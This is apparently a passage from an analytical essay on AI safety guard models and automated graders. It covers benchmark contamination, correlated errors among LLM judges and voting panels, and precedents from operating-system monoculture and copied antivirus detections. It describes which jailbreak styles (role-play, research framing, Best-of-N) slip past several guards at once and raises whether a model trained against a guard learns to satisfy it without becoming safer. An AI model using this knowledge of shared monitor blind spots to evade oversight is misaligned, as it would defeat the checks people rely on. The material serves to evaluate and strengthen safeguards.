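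However, the two sets also differ in their mix of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A guard that lets nearly everything through gets most harmless prompts right, so it scores lower on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. Young also gives each guard's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts, so we can calculate narrow limits for the share of harmful prompts it caught in each set.

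| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

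Llama Guard 3's accuracy was 26 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones, but it caught about the same share of the harmful prompts in both sets, so the different mix of prompts explains nearly all of its drop. The mix doesn't explain the drops of the three best guards, which caught more than 80% of the harmful public prompts and at most half of the harmful new ones.

Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B or the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 may suit real deployments better than Qwen3Guard. That advice is doubtful because Granite Guardian and Llama Guard both got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong. A small drop in accuracy is easy to achieve from a low starting point, and a guard that guessed at random would show no drop.

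The cause of the larger falls is also uncertain, and Young acknowledges that the results don't prove contamination. The new prompts use business and research settings that Young expected to be hard for guards, so they test a different kind of attack as well as unseen text. In one published example, the user claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get access to the company's supplier database. A guard trained to detect violence, hate or weapons might miss this request even if it was never trained on benchmark prompts.

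The results also show roughly how often guards fail together. Each of 291 harmful prompts got past at least seven of the ten guards. If the guards had failed independently, at their individual miss rates, the number would have been about 140. The overlap may come from hard prompts or from related guards, since the ten included three versions of Llama Guard and two each of ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian. Either way, a company that replaced one of these guards with another would still have missed many of the same prompts. Most of the 291 were role-play jailbreaks or requests presented as research. Role-play jailbreaks are common in public collections, so making an attack public evidently doesn't ensure that guards learn to catch it.

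### Evidence from outside safety

Researchers can use machine learning competitions to measure overfitting across many teams at once. On Kaggle, teams compete to make the best predictions from the same data. During a contest, the site publishes scores and rankings based on one part of a hidden test set, then uses the other part for the final ranking. Teams that tune their entries to the public scores tend to drop in the final ranking.

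Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared these falls with the similarity of the participants' code in 129 contests. Scores fell further in contests with more similar entries. Severe falls were about twice as common in the contests with the most similar entries, but scores fell no further in a typical contest with similar entries than in a typical contest with varied ones. Burtch kept the two measurements separate by taking similarity from participants' published code and the falls from teams that had published no code.

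This pattern resembles that of a shared guard, which makes little difference on most days and a large one when something goes wrong. Burtch presents the pattern as an association, not as proof that similarity causes overfitting. Most of the variation in similarity came from differences between the contests' tasks. A task with little data, for example, could lead teams both to similar solutions and to overfitting.

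Earlier research was more reassuring. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The same year, Recht and colleagues collected new pictures for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models were less accurate on the new pictures but ranked in nearly the same order, and the team attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures, not to years of tuning on the old ones.

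Young's results suggest that safety benchmark scores can be misleading about which guard is better, as well as too high. Qwen3Guard ranked first on the public prompts but fifth of the nine guards with published figures on the new ones. Rankings probably held up in Recht and colleagues' study because they gathered their new pictures in the same way as the old ones, while Young wrote prompts of a different kind. Attackers also have no reason to write prompts like those in a benchmark.

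A better test for safety would include two sets of new requests, one written to AdvBench's original instructions and one based on what real attackers send. If guards did well on the first set and badly on the second, the problem would be the benchmark's narrow range, and keeping its items secret would not help.

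## Automated graders that share the errors of the models they judge

New test requests are useful only if harmful answers to them can be identified. A grader usually does this, so its mistakes become part of the safety score.

The grader, a language model or a guard model, reads each answer, usually with the request and a rubric (written rules for what counts as harmful). It returns a label, or a number that the researchers turn into a label by choosing a cut-off. The share of answers labelled harmful is the attack success rate, and some developers publish the remainder as a safety score. If h is the true share of harmful answers, m the share of those that the grader misses and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels harmful, then:

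reported attack success rate = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f

Suppose a grader misses 20% of harmful answers (m) and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones (f). If a model gives harmful answers 30% of the time, the grader reports a rate of 27.5%, which is slightly too low. If a model does so 2% of the time, the grader reports 6.5%, more than three times too high, because nearly all the model's answers are harmless and the grader flags 5% of those.

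### One missed answer in three places

Suppose a classifier tends to miss harmful advice presented as fiction. Someone asks a model for a story in which a character tricks an elderly relative out of their savings, and the model writes one that contains a usable method.

If the developer uses this classifier to sort answers for training, it labels the story safe, and the story can enter the training data as an example of a good answer. Training data for guard models can lose such examples in a similar way. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes how several language models check each example, and the developers drop any example labelled unsafe that the models don't identify as unsafe. This removes labelling mistakes, but it also removes the harmful examples that are hardest to recognise, which a new guard most needs in its training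 data.

The choice of classifier can greatly change which training images count as safe. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, the classifier LlavaGuard rated about 7.8 million training images as safe. Two other classifiers flagged 1% to 2% of those images, but Llama Guard 3 flagged 12.5%, or nearly a million. Without human labels, nobody can tell how many of these were LlavaGuard's misses and how many were Llama Guard 3's false alarms.

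The developer then uses the same classifier to guard the model's output. The model has learned that such stories are acceptable, so it writes another one for a user, and the guard lets it through. When the safety team tests the system with similar requests, the classifier grades the answers and again labels the stories safe. The developer sees a good score and has no reason to replace the classifier.

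A safety test can be meaningless if the same guard model both filters a system's answers and grades them. If the guard blocks every answer it labels unsafe, a copy with the same settings will find nothing harmful in the answers that get through, so the system will get a perfect score however bad the guard is.

Using a close relative of the guard as the grader is only somewhat better than using the guard itself. Suppose the guard and the grader each miss 20% of harmful answers, so that 20 out of 100 get past the guard. A grader with independent errors would catch 16 of those 20, but if the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, the grader would catch only eight.

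In one published case, the same guard model may have both graded a model and protected the finished system. NVIDIA offers a "safety recipe" for companies that adapt open models, and reports that it raised a model's content safety score from 88% to 94%. One of the graders was Llama Nemotron Safety Guard v2, and the recipe uses Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B Content Safety to protect the finished system. NVIDIA doesn't state that these are the same model, but Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses "NemoGuard-8B" as a short name for Nemotron Safety Guard V2, so the two are probably identical or closely related.

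NVIDIA also graded with WildGuard, which makes the test less circular. But Ghosh and colleagues had chosen the models that labelled NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset by how closely their labels matched WildGuard's, so WildGuard is not fully independent of the first grader. NVIDIA has since marked the packaged version, *Safety for Agentic AI*, as deprecated.

Alibaba's researchers trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, with rewards that depended partly on whether Qwen3Guard labelled its answers safe. They then graded it with other models, in case it had learned to satisfy the guard without becoming safer. When the model answered without first writing out its reasoning, WildGuard rated 98.1% of its answers safe, up from 64.7% before training. The much larger Qwen3 235B rated 86.5% safe, up from 47.5%. Both graders found a large improvement, but the share of answers still rated unsafe was 1.9% with WildGuard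 and 13.5% with Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 235B also belongs to the same model family as the guard and the model under test, so it may share some of their errors.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A different grader helps more when it shares fewer mistakes with the model it judges. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

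| | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so differences between pairs of models are more informative than a comparison with random choice. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate of agreement on wrong answers by about seven percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about eight. On HELM, sharing a developer raised it by only two. Pairs of accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these connections.

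Some models are similar in ways that no one could predict from public information. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so someone who used one to check the other would have learned almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a number they call CAPA:

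CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of ten-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 49% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on about 1%, so they would agree on 50%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.5. CAPA is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

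Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. Qwen2.5 72B rated the small Qwen2.5 7B correct 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 67%. But on a multiple-choice version with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, and this held after Goel and colleagues accounted for the models' accuracy. The bias extended beyond a judge's own model family, so excluding that family from a ranking doesn't remove it.

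Kim and colleagues describe a simple way shared errors can distort grading. A judge that treats its own answer as correct will mark a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It will also mark down a better model for being right where the judge is wrong. A safety grader could similarly pass a harmful answer because, like the model it grades, it would have considered the request innocent. Neither study tested this with harmful requests.

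Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models in five groups of similar accuracy, counting only pairs from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this. If the trend continues, a developer who picks the best available model from another company as its grader may get one that makes errors similar to its own model's.

### Graders against human labels

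*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the largest audit of safety graders, used five methods to attack four open models with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. People then reviewed 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT classifier, an automatic grader, had flagged as harmful, and agreed on only 1,437. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other graders, including Llama Guard 3 and Aegis Guard, did only slightly better than chance.

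Grading errors can change which attack looks most dangerous. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives the grader many chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

Comparing these graders to a coin flip exaggerates how bad they are in ordinary use, because StrongREJECT had already flagged every answer in the set as harmful. A grader that always agreed with StrongREJECT would call all of them harmful and be right exactly half the time. Graders that shared StrongREJECT's errors would therefore score near chance, while graders with unrelated errors would have kept most of their usual accuracy.

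Another test points to shared errors. Three of the four graders fell from 51–59% accuracy to 17–30% on answers that all the other graders had misjudged. Some of those answers may simply have been hard to judge.

Nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had judged safe, so the audit can't show how much harm graders miss. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) provides evidence on this by comparing how eight graders from five organisations sorted the same 900 answers to jailbreak prompts into refusals, evasions, harmful compliance and gibberish. The share each grader labelled as harmful compliance ranged from 1.0% for Llama 3.1 8B to 24.8% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

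Llama 3.1 8B graded 900 answers from another model and found no harmful compliance, while the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 128 cases. The two still agreed on 78% of the answers because most were obvious refusals, so the agreement rate alone would have made Llama look reasonably reliable.

Small models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral all made this mistake, mostly by labelling harmful answers as evasions. Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B missed all 26 harmful answers that Gemini had found to the fictional prompts in the first set, while gpt-oss-20b identified all of them. Bin Safi suspects that the rubric misled the small models because it lists fiction and role-play as signs of evasion. If so, a few lines of instructions caused the shared errors, and switching to another developer's small model would have helped little. However, larger models and those that reason before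 answering graded well with the same rubric. Rerunning the graders with a different rubric would test this explanation.

Bin Safi did not assume Gemini's labels were correct, and a small human check suggests they were too lenient. People who labelled a sample of the first set found harmful compliance in an estimated 27% of the answers, compared with 17% for Gemini on the same items.

Other studies are more favourable to automated graders. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared a language model's safe-or-unsafe labels with those of native speakers of Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was between 0.81 and 0.84. In the experiment on distilling refusals described earlier, Zhang and colleagues had people grade 300 answers. People called 136 of them unsafe, and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe. The similar totals suggest that the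 grader was not badly biased, although mistakes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

Differences in subject and type of answer probably explain much of the disagreement between these studies. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), graders are better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Many guards are also weak in finance, so an application's guard and grader could both miss bad financial advice even if they share no model or training data.

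A grader can also do well on one benchmark and badly on another. In tests that WildGuard's developers published in 2024, a grader built for HarmBench had an F1 of 84 on that benchmark's answers but 46 on WildGuard's test set. People can also manipulate graders, so a low attack success rate is weaker evidence of safety when the system under test could influence the grader's verdict.

### Combining several graders

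A common reply to these problems is to let several graders vote. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much such a panel is worth with a formula that follows from the variance calculation for correlated monitors. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then:

equivalent independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models, each given two kinds of instructions. The average correlation was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The researchers also had judges choose the better answer in each of 300 pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and compared the choices with the dataset's labels.

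| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 0.32 | 1.8 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| All 11 models | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The three leading models from different companies had the most similar errors, and their combined vote was slightly less accurate than the average for the three models individually. Combining large and small models gave the best result, although differences of two or three points are within the margin of error for 300 pairs.

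Some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the labels. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and two judges each make independent mistakes on 5% of items. Both judges will appear wrong on most of the mislabelled items, so each will seem about 91% accurate and their errors will seem to have a correlation of about 0.4. On RewardBench, a general benchmark for judges, the three leading models were 91% to 93% accurate with a correlation of 0.56, so wrong labels could account for a good part of that correlation.

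Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed the correlation among the small models, but those models make many more mistakes of their own. Label errors also affect the finding that better models make more similar mistakes, because they make up a larger share of a model's apparent mistakes as it improves.

Voting has limits in other tasks too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges and was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Better methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11%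 of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models gave the right answer to 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote doesn't show which one.

Choosing judges separately for each item may work better than using a fixed panel. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a method that predicts which judges will be reliable on an item and uses only those. The method still fails on items where even the judges it ranks highest do badly.

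Averaging is a poor way to combine graders when a single miss could be serious. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested graders on conversations about mental health. In the most dangerous item, a chatbot's response to someone at risk of self-harm was not urgent enough, but its average empathy score across several graders was still good because one lenient grader raised it.

An alternative is to treat an answer as suspect if any grader flags it. This catches more harm but also adds false alarms, so people would have to check the flagged answers. If three graders each wrongly flag 5% of harmless answers and their mistakes are independent, together they would wrongly flag about 14%.

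Neither rule helps with harm that every grader misses. People can find that harm only by reading answers that all the graders passed. If 3% of those answers are harmful, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

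## Two precedents: software monoculture and copied antivirus detections

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from tests, most of them recent, but computer security has a longer record of shared parts failing in ordinary use. The dominance of one operating system in the early 2000s and the antivirus industry's practice of copying verdicts both resemble the situation of guard models.

### The case against one operating system

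*CyberInsecurity*, by seven security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software (programs for people's own computers) sold in the United States in 2002, so most computers had the same flaws. Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next), spread quickly because the next computer was likely to have the same flaws as the last.

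Spare equipment doesn't help against such an attack. A hospital with two generators can keep running if one breaks down because both are unlikely to fail at once, but a backup computer with the same flaw can be infected by the same worm. Geer and colleagues concluded that only diversification, meaning the use of different kinds of computers and operating systems, protects against failures that spread.

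Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, gave two reasons why a popular product suffers more from malicious software than a rare one. Attackers prefer it because it offers more victims, and an infection spreads faster because each attempt is more likely to reach a vulnerable machine. Suppose each infected computer tries to infect three others before its owner cleans it. If 94% of computers are vulnerable, each infected computer infects 2.8 others on average and the outbreak grows. At 50% it infects 1.5 and the outbreak grows more slowly, and at 25% it infects 0.75 and the outbreak dies out.

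Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or a government. They thought this would remove the monoculture risk, which seems too optimistic, because in the example the worm would still spread, and a single flaw could still affect half the machines. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the specifications rivals needed to make compatible products, so that customers could switch more easily.

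The report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had campaigned against Microsoft in competition cases, though it said the specialists reached their conclusions independently. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer lost his job at the consulting company @Stake after co-writing the report. The article also reported that little had changed three years later because companies still saved money by standardising. In the debate *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, Geer (2004) acknowledged that avoiding the danger would be "neither cheap nor easy".

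### Costs, settings and weakest links

In an essay in Communications of the ACM's *Inside Risks Columns, 2004* (2004), computer scientist Mark Stamp accepted that software diversity helps and asked why there was so little of it. He pointed to the Blaster worm, which infected more than 1.4 million systems in under a month in 2003. Each buyer gains from choosing the popular product because support for it is easy to find, but the risk falls on everyone. Companies that choose a guard model have much the same incentive.

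Stamp also pointed out a limit of diversity. Computers need common protocols to communicate, and some attacks exploit the protocols themselves. In SYN flooding, for example, an attacker overwhelms a server by starting many connections and never completing them. Switching to a different operating system doesn't help if it follows the same protocol.

Bruce Schneier (2010), who had co-written the 2003 report, took back part of its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. Two computers with the same operating system can still have different settings, firewalls and antivirus programs. He estimated that the Storm worm reached between one million and ten million of more than a billion possible victims.

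Schneier also thought the report had underestimated the cost of diversity. A company that runs two operating systems needs staff who understand both, and he considered one system set up by experts far safer than two set up by less expert staff. Two systems also add little diversity, and if a break-in anywhere exposes the whole network, an attacker can attack the weaker one.

The US Air Force faced this choice in 2007, when it planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University held a workshop on the plan, and the results appear in a report by Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. The report sorts attacks by the kind of weakness they exploit:

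| Type of attack | What it exploits | Effect of identical software |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | Mistakes in how someone set up a computer | Helps defenders, because experts can prepare one secure setup for every machine |
| Technology attack | Errors in the software itself | Helps attackers, because the same error is on every machine |
| Trust attack | Computers that trust others on their network | Helps defenders somewhat, because a varied network gives attackers more ways in |

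Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead because they believed configuration mistakes were the main weakness at the time, though they had no data to confirm this. They expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the easy mistakes were gone, so they made their advice conditional on the Air Force adding artificial diversity.

Artificial diversity gives every computer the same program but randomly varies its internal details from one computer to another. Windows Vista, for example, placed parts of the operating system at different memory addresses on different machines. An attack that needs an exact address will usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. The protection depends on chance, and a crash may be nearly as harmful as a break-in if the computer is needed in combat. Birman and Schneider (2009) still argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*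 that a monoculture with automated diversity is a very sensible defence.

Another argument for monoculture is that one platform is easier to patch. The workshop listed this among the benefits but didn't examine it. Schneier credited fast patches and new antivirus signatures with helping to limit worms, but Slammer is a counterexample, because Microsoft's patch was six months old when the worm struck. Geer and colleagues explained that many home users didn't know how to install patches, while operators of critical systems feared that a patch would break something. A single platform gives the developer fewer patches to write, but it doesn't ensure that anyone installs them.

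### How many flaws operating systems share

The debate had few measurements until Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011) published *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*. They studied 1,887 security flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database recorded for 11 server operating systems between 1994 and September 2010, and counted how many affected more than one system.

| Pair of systems | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | Flaws in both |
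|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 481 | 343 | 253 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 201 | 369 | 61 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 142 | 258 | 53 |
| Solaris and Windows 2003 | 400 | 343 | 7 |
| Red Hat and Windows 2003 | 369 | 343 | 1 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 126 | 87 | 0 |

A common origin mattered most in whether two systems shared flaws. Windows 2003 reused much of Windows 2000, and about three quarters of its flaws were also in the older system. The two Linux systems shared fewer flaws than Garcia and colleagues had expected, apparently because each developer customises the common code. Similarly, in the image attack results, further training made two models with a common origin less vulnerable to the same attack.

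Garcia and colleagues then asked whether records of past flaws could help in choosing a diverse set of operating systems. They imagined a four-server service that works correctly as long as an attacker controls no more than one server. Using only flaws published up to 2005, they picked the four systems with the fewest flaws in common: Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD. Over the next five years, only one new flaw affected two of the four. If all four servers had run Debian, the single system with the best record, nine new flaws would have affected them all. These counts include only flaws in the operating system itself that an attacker could exploit over a network.

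That is good evidence for diversity when an attacker has to break into several servers. Diversity is a disadvantage when breaking into one server is enough, for example because all four store the same confidential file. Garcia and colleagues' figures imply that the four systems had at least 286 flaws of this kind between them over the whole period, compared with 25 for Debian alone. Separate guards around separate applications have the same disadvantage if a single leak is enough to cause the harm.

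Some flaws affected systems with little common code. A flaw in the design of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, affected nine of the 11 systems. Two others affected six systems each because those systems implemented other common protocols in similar ways. So Stamp's warning about protocols was right, although such flaws were rare.

*Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) added data up to the end of 2011. Of the 55 possible pairs of operating systems, 11 had no flaws in common, and 21 had no common flaws in the operating system itself that attackers could exploit over a network. The paper also discusses a less encouraging analysis of 2,356 official security warnings, 21% of which affected more than one vendor. That analysis covered all kinds of products, so it is weaker evidence about operating systems.

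These studies count flaws rather than attacks, so they can't show how often diversity would have stopped a real intrusion. They may overstate the danger from a shared flaw, since attackers might need different code for each system. They may also miss some shared flaws, because someone who finds a problem in Solaris doesn't necessarily check Windows for it.

### When the security product is the fault

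On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on business computers. More than eight million Windows computers crashed and kept restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The outage, which involved no attacker, disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks.

The update contained data to help Falcon recognise new attack techniques. According to The Hacker News (2024), the main cause of the crashes was that the update referred to 21 values, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The software crashed when it tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's program for checking updates did not detect the fault.

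CrowdStrike's engineers wrote a fix for the underlying error within a week. According to the company's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), a check added on 25 July stops the software from reading beyond the values it has, and the company had hired two outside firms to review its code and release process. According to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July.

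Microsoft put the number of affected computers at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. A small share can cause great disruption if it includes the computers that airlines and hospitals depend on, so Storm's reach of at most about 1% of its possible victims is less reassuring than Schneier found it. Market share is therefore an incomplete measure of the danger from a common guard model, because a guard that few applications use could still matter a great deal if those applications belong to banks.

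Slammer spread because people were too slow to install a patch, but the CrowdStrike outage shows that fast updates can also do damage, since the faulty update reached millions of computers before anyone noticed the problem. The developer of a hosted guard model can likewise correct an error for every customer at once, or introduce one just as quickly. A faulty update to a guard would probably produce wrong labels instead of a crash, and those could go unnoticed for much longer.

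### How antivirus companies came to copy verdicts

Antivirus scanners recognise malicious files partly by their signatures. A signature may be a characteristic stretch of code or a fingerprint, a number calculated from the whole file that changes whenever the file does. Antivirus companies receive far more new files than their analysts can examine, so relying on a rival's verdict can save them a lot of work.

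Anyone can submit a file to VirusTotal, a website Google bought in 2012, and see the verdicts of dozens of antivirus scanners. VirusTotal also shares files and results with the antivirus companies. A company that sees ten rivals flag a file can add its own detection without analyzing the file itself.

The Russian company Kaspersky Lab described a test of this practice in early 2010. Its staff created 20 harmless files and made their own scanner flag ten of them as malicious, then submitted the files to VirusTotal. About ten days later, up to 14 other companies were flagging those ten files.

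Because the files were harmless, so many companies are unlikely to have reached the same wrong verdict independently. They need not have copied it deliberately, since an automated system that uses rivals' verdicts would have the same effect. However, Kaspersky had an interest in showing that others relied on its work. The figure of 14 is also a maximum, so the typical number of copies may have been lower.

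In August 2015 Reuters published a more serious allegation from two unnamed former Kaspersky employees, who said the company had for more than a decade tricked rivals into flagging harmless files. In their account, engineers took a file from a common program, added code that made it look infected and sent it to VirusTotal anonymously. Rival scanners might then also flag the clean original, and customers could lose a file their computers needed. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast.

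Kaspersky denied running any such campaign and said it had been a victim of similar tampering itself. Reuters reported that executives at the three companies had earlier described attempts by unknown parties to cause false detections, but the executives did not comment on the claim that Kaspersky was responsible. The allegation remains unproven, but the 2010 test had already shown that a false detection could spread in this way.

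In May 2016, VirusTotal began requiring companies that wanted other scanners' results through its automated service to add their own scanner to the public site. New scanners also needed certification or an independent review. The change mainly targeted companies that used the results without contributing any. It didn't stop participants from copying one another, but it let outsiders see their verdicts and check for copying.

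Zhu and colleagues (2020) later found that the verdicts of some groups of scanners were still strongly correlated. Their paper, *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, recorded the daily verdicts of 65 scanners on more than 14,000 files over a year, and warned against treating the scanners in these groups as independent. Copying is one possible cause, but some companies license another company's scanner or have the same owner, which would produce the same pattern.

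The correlations matter because researchers often label a file malicious if a minimum number of scanners flag it. Suppose the minimum is five, and there are 60 scanners that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files. If their errors are independent, about one harmless file in 2,900 will be labeled malicious. But if four scanners copy a fifth, every harmless file the fifth flags will get at least five flags, so about one in 100 will be labeled malicious. A majority vote among AI graders has a similar problem when the graders make the same mistakes.

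Combining scanners can still be worthwhile. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (2009), Gashi and colleagues tested 32 antivirus products on 1,599 malicious samples collected over 178 days. They found that using two products and blocking whatever either one flagged could detect substantially more than using one. They tested only malicious files, so the study doesn't show how many extra false alarms the second scanner would have caused. Their data came from VirusTotal, so the products may already have influenced one another, which would have reduced the measured gain.

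### What carries over to AI safeguards

Copied labels are the closest parallel, since a mistake in GPT-4's labels could have passed through WildGuard to Aegis 2.0 much as Kaspersky's false detections spread. Such a mistake would be harder to remove than a bad signature, which an antivirus company can delete. A guard model doesn't store each label it learned as a separate entry, so its developers may have to retrain it.

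Copying is also harder to prove among guards than among antivirus products. Kaspersky knew that its files were harmless and that it had invented the detections. If two guards wrongly flag the same medical question, they may have learned from the same labels, or the question may look dangerous. Someone could plant distinctive wrong labels in a dataset and check whether later guards reproduce them, but this would deliberately damage the data.

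An attacker who finds a gap in a shared guard can use it against many applications, as with a flaw in Windows. Unlike a worm, which finds its next victim by itself, a jailbreak reaches another application only when someone submits it or leaves it where an AI agent will read it. The number of vulnerable applications therefore affects a jailbreak's spread less than a worm's, at least while agents rarely pass text to one another. Publishing a working prompt is still easy, so this difference protects less against determined attackers than against accidents.

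Schneier's point about expertise applies well to AI guards, since a small company that builds its own will probably make mistakes that a widely tested one avoids. A well-chosen default setting can also protect many customers who would not have found it themselves. The Air Force workshop's advice on artificial diversity is harder to follow. Randomizing memory addresses works because an attack needs an exact address, but a request in ordinary language does not have to be exact. Switching randomly between purifiers would also have done little against the image attacks described earlier.

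Identical copies of a program can also help protect one another. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that copies watch for attacks and warn the rest when one detects something, which is useful because they all have the same flaw. Applications that use the same guard could likewise warn one another about jailbreaks, if their operators are willing to share prompts that may contain users' private information.

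The warning would be less exact than an antivirus signature. A file's fingerprint matches practically nothing but that file, so a scanner can block the file without affecting others. Blocking the exact text of a jailbreak has almost no effect, because the attacker can change a few words. A guard has to recognise the meaning, and any rule broad enough to catch new wordings will also catch some harmless requests. But a guard may also stop an attack that nobody has reported, which a fingerprint can't do.

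Repairs to open guard models also take longer to reach users than software patches do. Windows can download and install its own patches, and public databases list which versions of a product have a given flaw. Open guard models have no standard equivalent, which is one reason old versions stay in use. Hosted guards are closer to antivirus software, because the provider can update them for everybody.

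Repairs to a guard are also harder to verify than repairs to software. Programmers can usually find the faulty line behind a software flaw, fix it and check that the old attack fails, although Geer and colleagues warned that patches to very complex software regularly create new flaws. A guard's errors are spread over many kinds of text, so a developer can only estimate from a sample how many remain. If a guard misses 20% of a certain kind of fraud request and retraining cuts that to 10%, a test on 100 such requests could easily show anything from 4 to 16 misses. Retraining may also make the guard worse at something nobody thought to test, as Llama Guard's upgrades did with privacy violations.

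## What shared tests and tools make possible: comparison, audit and repair

A test on 100 requests gives only a rough estimate of how much one guard misses. But a company choosing a guard, or a developer checking a repair, usually wants to know which of two versions is better. Testing both versions on the same requests answers that question more precisely than testing each on different requests.

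### Ranking two systems

Suppose one developer reports that its model gives harmful answers to 10% of 200 test requests, and another reports 5% for its own model on 200 different requests. The second model may be safer, but its developer may also have used milder requests or a more lenient grader, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. If both developers draw their requests at random from one large pool and use the same grader, the comparison can still be misleading, because one model may get harder requests by chance.

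*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for how much luck matters:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ·SE₁·SE₂)

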